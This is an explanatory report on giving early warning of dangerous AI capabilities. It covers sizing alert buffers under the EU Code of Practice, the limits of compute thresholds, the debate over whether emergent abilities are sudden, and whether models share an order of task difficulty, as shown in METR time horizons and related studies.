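The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk based largely on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards for each.

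They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions. Neither Google nor Anthropic promises a dated forecast in its own framework. Such forecasts would be useful for early warning because people could later compare them with what happened.

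Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and for safeguards that work less well than hoped. It should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, the kind of record that Barnett and Thiergart found missing in 2024. The Code sets no formula or minimum size for the margin, so a signatory could in principle justify a very small one.

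Between full assessments, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, for example after a set time or amount of training compute.

### How to size a buffer

A hypothetical developer needs stronger safeguards once a model can complete 40-hour software tasks. The length of task its models can complete doubles every four months. The developer tests every three months and takes three months to put safeguards in place.

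In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert threshold at one test. The developer doesn't find out that its models have passed the threshold until the next test, three months later, and then needs another three months to respond. Ability therefore grows for six months, or 6/4 = 1.5 doublings, before the safeguards are ready. To have them ready in time, the developer must set the alert at

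40 / 2^(6/4) = 40 / 2.83 ≈ 14 hours.

By the time the alert goes out, the developer's best model can complete tasks that take about 24 hours, and three months later its best model can complete tasks that take 40 hours.

This assumes accurate measurement. If the true figure could be twice the measured one, perhaps because of poor elicitation, a model that scores 7 hours may really be at 14, so the alert belongs at about 7. In general,

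alert threshold = T / (m × 2^((g + r)/d)),

where T is the threshold capability, m the possible measurement error, g the gap between tests, r the time needed to respond and d the doubling time.

| | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Test every 3 months, respond in 3 | 14 hours | 5 hours |
| The same, with measurements possibly off by a factor of two | 7 hours | 2.5 hours |
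| Test every month, respond in 3 | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| Test every 3 months, respond in 12 | 3 hours | 13 minutes |

The right-hand column is realistic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an earlier acceleration, in which the best score on a combined index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

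Suppose progress doubles in speed and the developer leaves the alert at 14 hours. If a model scores just below 14 hours on one test, its successor three months later will be able to complete 40-hour tasks. The alert will then go out on the day the threshold capability arrives, with no lead time. To keep the 14-hour alert, the developer would have to test practically every day. The buffer fails even though the tests are accurate, because it was based on an old rate of progress.

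With a two-month doubling time, a response that takes a year requires an alert at 13-minute tasks, which leading models passed long ago. When a response takes many doublings, the developer should start work without waiting for a precursor.

Low alert thresholds can lead to false alarms. If the developer sets the alert at 5 hours and the doubling time turns out to be four months, the threshold capability arrives a year after the alert. An alert meant to cover six months would then count as a false alarm, and managers would be tempted to raise the alert threshold. Under the formula, they should raise it if progress has slowed, measurement has improved, or the developer can test or respond faster. The absence of harm after the last alert is a poor reason on its own.

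Anthropic's old buffer looks thin on this calculation. Its worst-case margin, a factor of 1.5, lasts about ten weeks if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and about five weeks if it grows 81-fold. The calculation assumes steady growth, but a sudden jump could use up any of these buffers immediately.

### Why computing power is a weak trigger

Basing the warning on the computing power used in training would be simpler. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and the figure doesn't depend on elicitation or on the model's cooperation. Lawmakers have used computing power for these reasons. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10^26 to define the models it covers.

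But better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so an alert set at that level would have missed them.

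A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective over time. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 training operations, the amount a dangerous capability requires today, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. In two years, a developer could reach that capability with a ninth as many operations, about 1.1 × 10^25, without crossing the threshold. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to know the rate of algorithmic progress, and it would cover more and more harmless models.

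backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes Anthropic's disclosure as very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply points out that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models, and that the largest may well have used more. So a compute limit can still catch some frontier models, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A high figure is a decent reason to test a model. A low figure is a bad reason not to.

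Effective compute was meant to solve this problem by also counting improvements in training methods. But to convert an improvement into an equivalent amount of compute, researchers have to compare the performance of models trained with and without it, and the result depends on which kind of performance they measure. If a new method makes models much better at hacking but barely better at predicting text, a conversion based on text prediction will understate the danger, and the developer will still need to test for hacking.

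In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the main training run, so it falls as the model improves, whether through more computing power or better methods. The limits would work like a series of alert thresholds, and each laboratory would commit not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

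Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they can attack a network, and a developer who watched only the loss could miss a dangerous gain that came entirely from the later stage.

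## Training experiments on gradual and sudden gains

The buffer calculations above rely on abilities growing steadily. Researchers have studied whether they do by training similar models of different sizes, and by saving copies of a single model, called checkpoints, during training.

### Emergent abilities

The worry about sudden gains became widespread with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. In one example, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped well above chance at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at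 68 billion.

Developers can misread a score that stays flat as models grow, as happened with Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM, a similar model with 540 billion parameters and roughly eight times the training compute, later scored above chance without that change.

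The model size at which an ability appears also varies. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance, while a PaLM model less than half the size of either scored above it. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and design changes may explain the difference. Like computing power, model size is therefore a weak basis for triggering an alert.

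### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right to succeed. If the steps are independent and equally hard, its chance of success is its chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Success on each step | Steps right, on average | Whole task finished |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 of 10 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 of 10 | 60% |

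The number of correct steps rises steadily, but the share of finished tasks seems to jump. A developer who gives the model that gets 50% of steps right 100 attempts at the task will see no successes about 91% of the time, and may well report that the model can't do it.

Longer tasks make this worse. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that as the number of parts grows, all-or-nothing scores rise over a narrower range of per-part reliability, closer to 100%. Success on a ten-step task rises from 1% to 50% as per-step reliability goes from 63% to 93%. With 100 steps, the same rise happens between 95.5% and 99.3%.

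In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring of this kind explains most reported jumps. They start from the fact that a model's loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. For a model with N parameters, they write the loss as (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α negative. Then

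chance of getting one token right: p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

chance of getting all L tokens right: about p^L

average number of wrong tokens: about L × (1 − p)

As N grows, the number of wrong tokens falls smoothly, while the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero over a wide range of N and then rises sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As model size increased, scores jumped when only a perfect answer counted, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same outputs. Adding more test questions showed that even the smallest models gave some perfect answers. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that annotators had labelled emergent appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules, which required either an exact match with the target text or the correct option in a multiple-choice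 question.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they measured loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for sudden jumps in scores, and pointed out that the improving loss didn't let anyone predict the scale at which a jump would come.

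Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) object in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the score people care about may be all-or-nothing. This is often true of dangerous tasks, since an intruder who gets nine steps out of ten right still doesn't get into the network. Scoring individual steps doesn't make the danger arrive gradually, but it may let a developer anticipate it. A developer who counts only finished tasks sees the success rate go from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, while one who counts steps could set an alert for when the model gets 50% of steps right, at which point it still almost always fails the whole task.

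### Measuring progress before the first success

The simplest partial score gives credit for milestones on the way to the goal. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to complete adventure games, reports four sets of runs. In two of them, the agents finished no games but reached 16% and 33% of the milestones. In the other two, they reached 62% and 68% of the milestones and finished 7% and 33% of the games, respectively. The milestone score showed progress between the two sets with no finished games, but it differed little between the two sets with some. Milestone scores can also mislead if the early milestones are trivial, or if an agent reaches the goal by a route the designers didn't plan to credit.

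Testers can also run each step separately, starting the model with the earlier steps already complete, and multiply the success rates. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), from Google DeepMind, used this method. It is good at measuring rare successes. If a model succeeds at each of two steps 10% of the time, it completes both 1% of the time, and 100 full attempts have a 37% chance of containing no success. Running each step 100 times would give about ten successes at each step.

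But the product of the step success rates can be far too low. Suppose a model refuses half the time at the start of a run, but otherwise completes all ten steps. It finishes the whole task 50% of the time. If testers run each step separately, it refuses half the attempts at every step, and the product is about 0.1%. The product can also be too high if testers start the model from a tidier state than it would have reached by itself.

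Another approach is to give the model many attempts and ask whether any succeeds. With a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

so a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Even 1,000 failures leave some doubt. They are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a success rate of 0.3%, which on the ten-step task means getting about 56% of the steps right. Many attempts can also exaggerate ability. Ten blind guesses at a four-option question will include the correct answer 94% of the time, and a real attacker may get no second try if the first one raises the alarm.

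When the correct answer is short, testers can measure the probability the model assigns to it. This probability can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand while the model still almost never produces the answer. This measure works less well for long tasks, because they usually have many correct solutions and the probability of any one of them understates the model's chance of success.

Scores built from such probabilities can also improve when the model has learned nothing useful. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, give the Brier score as an example. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. A model that confidently picks one of four options at random averages 1.5. If it learns to give every option 25%, its score falls to 0.75, but it still can't tell which answer is right.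 Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared under the Brier score, and some of that smooth improvement may have happened without the model getting better at identifying the right answer.

Finally, testers can measure how much human help the model needs. In the "expert bits" method of Phuong and colleagues, the model proposes several next actions, and an expert picks the first that would make progress. Choices further down the list count as more bits of information, and each bit halves the estimated chance that the model would have succeeded alone. The method distinguishes a model that needs help once from one that needs it constantly, but it counts one bit even when the expert accepts the first suggestion. If a model gets ten easy steps right at the first suggestion, its estimated chance of success is therefore 1/2^10, or about 0.1%, even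 if it would have finished every time on its own.

Hints are a cruder version of the same idea. In *Memphis* (2026), a simulated lamp-making project, an agent averaged 1.0 lamps per trial without hints and 9.2 with a hint about where to buy parts, who could wire them and which stands to use. The agent could do most of the work but could not find this information itself. For misuse, the score with hints may be more realistic, since a criminal who knows the trade would supply the hints.

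A hint can also raise the score without producing a correct result. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) describes a planning task on which an agent scored 0.31 without help, 0.62 when testers supplied the correct population data, and 0.85 when they suggested the right algorithm instead. In the 0.85 run, the agent applied the algorithm properly to its own incorrect data, so its final answer was wrong.

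### Jumps that survive better scoring

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of 12 tests, scores rose smoothly from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, whatever their size. These four were two broad multiple-choice exams (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese) and two versions of a set of mathematics word problems. When the researchers rescored the exams using the probability of the correct answer, scores still stayed flat at first. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and a test of common sense.

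After the turning point, scores climbed gradually, so a developer would still have had some notice before a model became good at exams. But the exam scores didn't show that the turning point was near. A developer who already knew the figure of 2.2 could have used pretraining loss to tell. However, somebody has to train a model past the turning point to find that figure, and it can't simply be applied to models trained on different text.

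In much smaller models, some gains are more abrupt. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. One task was to continue a sequence the model had just seen. The probability of the correct answer stayed very small, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so the jump took less than 1% of training. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, and some of the smallest never made it.

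The jump came when the models learned which earlier words to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, and this alone recovered most of the missing performance. The models had apparently already learned everything else the skill required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends searching for internal measures that change before the visible jump, but here the attention patterns changed at the same time as the score.

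These were tiny models predicting a single token. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one example at a time because the jump came at slightly different times for different examples, so an average over many examples would rise less sharply. A broad capability, such as breaking into a network, probably combines many small skills that arrive at different times, so it could look gradual even if each skill arrives suddenly.

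Chance also affects whether a model learns a task. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models of several sizes to add long numbers, with 200 copies at each size that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting point and similar details of training. The models trained on sequences up to 35 digits long and were tested on sequences of 40. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, and a continuous error score showed the same split. The share of successful copies rose gradually with model size.

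They found a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its final layers and retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned the multiple-choice format, while the rest scored at least as well as guessing. Every copy of a model three times the size learned the format.

These results give some support to both sides of the scoring dispute. Each model either has the skill or lacks it, even under better scoring, but the probability that a model gets the skill changes smoothly with size. Researchers who train only one model at each size may therefore see either a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending on luck.

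For early warning, the most useful result is that a few copies succeeded at sizes where most still failed. Training many small copies and looking for rare successes could therefore warn of a skill that larger models will reliably have. If 30% of copies at a given size learn the skill, a developer who trains only one copy has a 70% chance of missing it, and one who trains five still has a 17% chance.

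Jumps also occur during reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss doesn't measure. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus followed by abrupt gains in two model families, on tasks that included program-writing puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls. The score was the share of problems on which the model passed every check, and this all-or-nothing scoring may explain part of the abruptness.

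Some sudden gains have a visible precursor. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studies grammar in models with 35 million to 130 million parameters. It reports that the models first do well on examples whose phrases appeared in the training text, and only later on unfamiliar ones. The familiar examples are therefore a natural precursor task, at least for grammar.

### Forecasting an ability that no model has yet

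Snell and colleagues tried to predict the turning point using only models that still scored near chance. They had noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the turning point come earlier, in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it come earlier still. So they fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data and fitted the curve

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

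where E is the pretraining loss at which scores start to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C come from the data. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, to predict when a model would start to succeed without fine-tuning. They checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss.

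The method gave only short warning. On two tasks, it worked with models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the turning point (factors of 4.3 and 3.9). On the other two, the factors were only 1.9 and 2.3. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a factor of 4.3 gives eight months of warning and a factor of 1.9 gives three and a half. If it grows 81-fold a year, both periods halve.

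The method predicts when a model will first beat chance. Expert performance may come much later, which would add to the lead time. But an attacker who has a copy of the model can also fine-tune it, and so gain the ability earlier than forecast for the ordinary model. The method also needs training examples of the task, which would be hazardous to collect for weapons work. Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for agents that must combine many skills.

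They also made a forecast for a difficult programming test, on which the largest of Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. They predicted that models of this type would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test the prediction on.

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) uses models with at most 1 billion parameters to predict the reasoning scores of much larger ones. The method measures how well the small model predicts a leading model's written reasoning, giving more weight to the parts that matter for the task. Of the methods compared, it correlated most strongly with the larger models' scores, across six reasoning tests and models of up to 32 billion parameters. A developer can use it to predict whether a new model will catch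 up, but because it needs a leading model that can already write out the reasoning, it is little help with a capability that no model has.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews other work that uses small models to help developers choose between sets of training data, scoring the models by the probabilities they give to answers. Results on five standard tests were more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the final model's compute. Predicting which data will produce the better model is different from predicting when a model will become dangerous.

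Forecasts based on pretraining loss have a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, got worse, changed direction, fluctuated too much or showed no trend. The same task could also behave differently between studies. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, although the two shared several training datasets.

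These results don't contradict those of Du and colleagues, who kept the training data and model design fixed. Loss predicts test scores well under those conditions. A company that changes its data and methods with every new model is closer to the situation Lourie and colleagues describe.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on how the probability of the correct answer compares with those of a few specific wrong ones. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 30% and no other option more than 25% gets the question right. A larger model that gives the correct answer 35% but one wrong answer 40% gets it wrong, even though its probability for the correct answer is higher. A forecaster therefore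 has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as that of the correct one.

### Where the dispute stands

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, but the disagreement is narrower than it was in 2023. All-or-nothing scoring clearly produces some of the jumps. Finer-grained scoring often reveals earlier progress, but it clearly doesn't remove every jump.

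It is not yet known whether sudden gains in narrow skills add up to sudden gains in the broad capabilities that safety frameworks cover. If a model learns many skills at scattered times, the broad capability should grow gradually, and partial scores should give advance warning. But a model that lacks only one of the necessary skills could gain the capability almost at once. None of these experiments tested a threshold capability, and the ones that trained many copies used models far smaller than today's leading ones. Zhao and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to repeat such training at large scale, so a developer with one new frontier model has no other copies to show whether a jump was typical or due to chance.

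## Comparisons across models on the order of skills

Training experiments can follow a skill closely as it develops, but usually in models far smaller than the leading ones. To study larger models, researchers compare the scores of many released models on many tasks. If models from different developers gain skills in much the same order, easier ones first, a developer can choose a precursor by checking which tasks weaker models already pass.

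### What a perfect order would look like

On a Guttman scale, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman, anyone who passes a hard item also passes every easier one. If the items run from easy to hard, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, every set of results is a run of ones followed by a run of zeros. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) writes the pattern as (1, …, 1, 0, …, 0). Suppose six models attempt three tasks:

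| Model | Fix a bug | Add a feature | One-day project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only model E breaks the order. Changing one of the 18 results would make the scale perfect, so 94% of them fit. But a developer who used adding a feature as the warning for one-day projects would have had no warning for model E, one of the two models that could complete such a project.

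A designer can get a scale with fewer exceptions by selecting items that fit it. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (2015) describes an algorithm that selects topics in online courses so that students' results form a Guttman scale. The algorithm's ranking of the topics by difficulty correlated at 0.8 with the course coordinator's. A designer of precursor tasks could likewise discard every task that breaks the order, but would then have to check the order on models that weren't used to choose the tasks.

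Model E may also have been unlucky. Item-response models, which psychologists use to analyse exams, allow for luck by giving each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty. In the simplest version,

chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model has a 50% chance of passing a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance of passing a task two units easier. If it attempts each task once, it will pass the harder one and fail the easier one about 6% of the time (0.50 × 0.12), even though the order of difficulty is real. More attempts help to separate bad luck from a true exception. If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing the easier task six times out of six through bad luck alone is about three in a million.

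This version gives each model a single ability, so it assumes that the order of task difficulty is the same for all models. Its fit to real results is therefore evidence for or against that assumption.

### A few factors behind most scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills. It used principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and code, the third mainly programming, and the three together explained about 97%.

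They then used these three numbers to predict how a model would do on other tasks, with a logistic curve like the one above. They call such curves observational scaling laws, because anyone can fit them to existing models without training new ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, curves fitted to weaker models predicted the scores of stronger ones accurately, and much better than training compute did. Ruan and colleagues registered their predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 new models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up, which is good evidence because nobody could have adjusted the curves after seeing the results. The check was much more limited for agents that act over many steps, since they held out only GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

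A similar general factor appears in more recent models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of frontier models on 12 benchmarks, using a leaderboard from July 2026. One model can count several times, at different settings of reasoning effort. The first component explained 79.4% of the variation. But newer models are better at nearly everything, so two unrelated skills will correlate because both improve with time. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the date trend, that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, so the general factor is still large but smaller than the raw correlations imply.

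Even a genuine correlation between two skills does not show which one comes first. If the same models pass both the precursor and the dangerous task, as in the earlier example of 100 models, the correlation is perfect but the precursor gives no advance warning. If 60 of 100 models pass the precursor, 40 of those also pass the dangerous task, and the remaining 40 fail both, the correlation drops to 0.67. This precursor is still useful, because 20 models pass it without being dangerous. Developers should therefore count how many models pass each task without passing the other. Observational scaling laws are more informative about order than the components alone, since each curve shows how much general ability a model needs before its score on a task starts to rise.

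### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizons use an order that comes from people. The working assumption is that a task is harder for a model the longer it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals on tasks that ranged from picking out a shell script from four file names (three seconds) to speeding up a program for testing trading strategies (eight hours). For most tasks, they took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time, t. For each model they then fitted

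chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the language of item response, log h is the model's ability and log t is the task's difficulty. An ordinary item-response analysis would estimate the difficulties from the models' own results. METR takes them from people, so the models' results could have contradicted the order.

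Models tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. The logarithm of the time humans need for a task explained about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate.

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source updated to October 2026, puts METR's current estimate of the doubling time after 2023 at about 129 days (95% range 104 to 158). It lists a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and no estimate for several newer models. The figures for the strongest models are also less stable. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

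The curves are fairly shallow. In the original paper, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed 50% of the time. The formula is symmetrical, so with a factor of five, a model that finishes half of all eight-hour projects would finish about 20% of 40-hour ones. The hypothetical developer who set an alert at half of the one-day projects to warn of week-long ones would therefore receive it when the model could already complete about a fifth of the week-long projects.

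Results also scatter widely around each curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. If a model's chance of success depended only on how long a task takes people, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Something other than length often determines whether a model can do a task, so a developer learns more from adding new tasks of the same length than from repeating the old ones.

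### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and compared it with the time humans take to do the task. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

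A developer who used three-minute tasks as a warning for 30-minute ones would have had less lead time than the tenfold gap suggests. The same could happen with longer tasks. METR's longest take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for the straight-line relationship to continue beyond that. If week-long tasks turned out to be no harder than day-long ones, a fivefold buffer would give very little warning.

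Task length matters much less in other kinds of work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge 41 models' answers to more than 6,000 workplace tasks. The workers found 60% of the answers usable without edits, and that share was only about 6.6 percentage points lower when tasks were ten times longer. With the slope METR found in software, the share would have fallen to about 20% or less. The decline was not statistically significant in roughly half of the job families.

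The two studies measure different things. Mertens and colleagues relied on workers' reports of how long tasks take and whether they thought a manager would accept the answer, and kept only tasks on which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would save time. METR's tasks are mostly scored automatically as pass or fail. But METR's follow-up work on video understanding, which Nguyen and Fithian cite, also found only a weak link between how long a task takes a human and whether a model succeeds at it. Where a model does almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, its passing the short ones gives no advance warning that it will pass the long ones, and the developer needs some other measure of difficulty.

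### Easy for people, hard for models

Models have uneven abilities and can fail at things that most people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark from November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and closely related versions of each question, the average fell to 86%.

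On a Guttman scale based on human difficulty, a model that can win a programming contest would never miscount coffee mugs. The results break this order, though perhaps less badly than they seem to. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. The errors are also concentrated, with 73% involving visual perception. A model that miscounts mugs could still be excellent at finding flaws in software, and a developer would be wrong to rule that out because the model failed a task that looks easier.

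The mismatch also appears in text tasks. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with people on *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, each attempted by about 10,000 human solvers. The rank correlation between human difficulty and how often models missed an answer was between 0.28 and 0.42, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that how well human markers agreed on a short-answer question didn't predict how well language models would mark it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI can also quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

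Some of the mismatch depends on whose times are used as the human baseline. Kwa and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on a few real tasks from METR's own codebase. The models failed all 30 runs of one task, adding simple comments to ten files, which took the code's maintainers less than five minutes. An outside contractor needed 93 minutes, and by that measure the failures are not very surprising. The maintainers already knew the code, so their times made the task look easier than it was for a newcomer.

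Asking a model to rank the tasks by difficulty cannot replace timing people on them. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of how hard exam questions are for students agreed more closely with one another than with the students' results.

A precursor only requires models to share an order of difficulty with one another, not with humans. The evidence for a shared order among models is stronger than the evidence for a match with humans, but it is still mixed. The average correlation on METR's tasks was 0.73, while *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found only 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs of models on individual multiple-choice questions. Lucky guesses probably account for part of the difference. Developers should therefore rank candidate precursors by how earlier models did on them, and treat human intuition as a first guess. *BRIDGE* (2026) learns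 a scale of difficulty from models' results and then calibrates it to human completion times, so researchers can estimate how long the tasks in a new benchmark would take people without timing anyone.

### Whether one skill helps a model learn another

Scores from released models can show which skill came first, but not whether the second skill depended on the first. A researcher could test this by training some copies of a model on the easier skill and others on the same amount of unrelated material, then training all of them on the harder skill. If the first group needs fewer examples to learn the harder skill, training on the easier one speeds up that learning. If copies in the second group learn the harder skill while still failing the easier one, the easier one isn't necessary.

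Watching a model during training is not enough to tell whether one ability helps with another. The grammar models described earlier did well on familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, but the first ability may not have helped with the second. Baherwani and colleagues identified the component that the model lacked by copying attention patterns between checkpoints, but they didn't test whether practice on one task prepares a model for another, which a developer choosing a precursor would want to know.

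Comparisons across models offer at most hints about the order in which skills develop. In the forecasts of Ruan and colleagues, programming scores carried a lot of weight in predicting how well models work as agents. This may be because agents need to be able to program, or because the developers who train hardest on code also do more of the other things that make good agents.

Skills may also rise together because models get better at correcting their own mistakes. In samples of failed runs read by Kwa and colleagues, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1.

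### What released models have in common

If 100 language models acquire skills in the same order, the reason may be that companies train them in similar ways, and a new training method could change that order. Similarly, if every school teaches long division before algebra, pupils will learn them in that order, and results from a thousand such schools won't show whether algebra requires long division.

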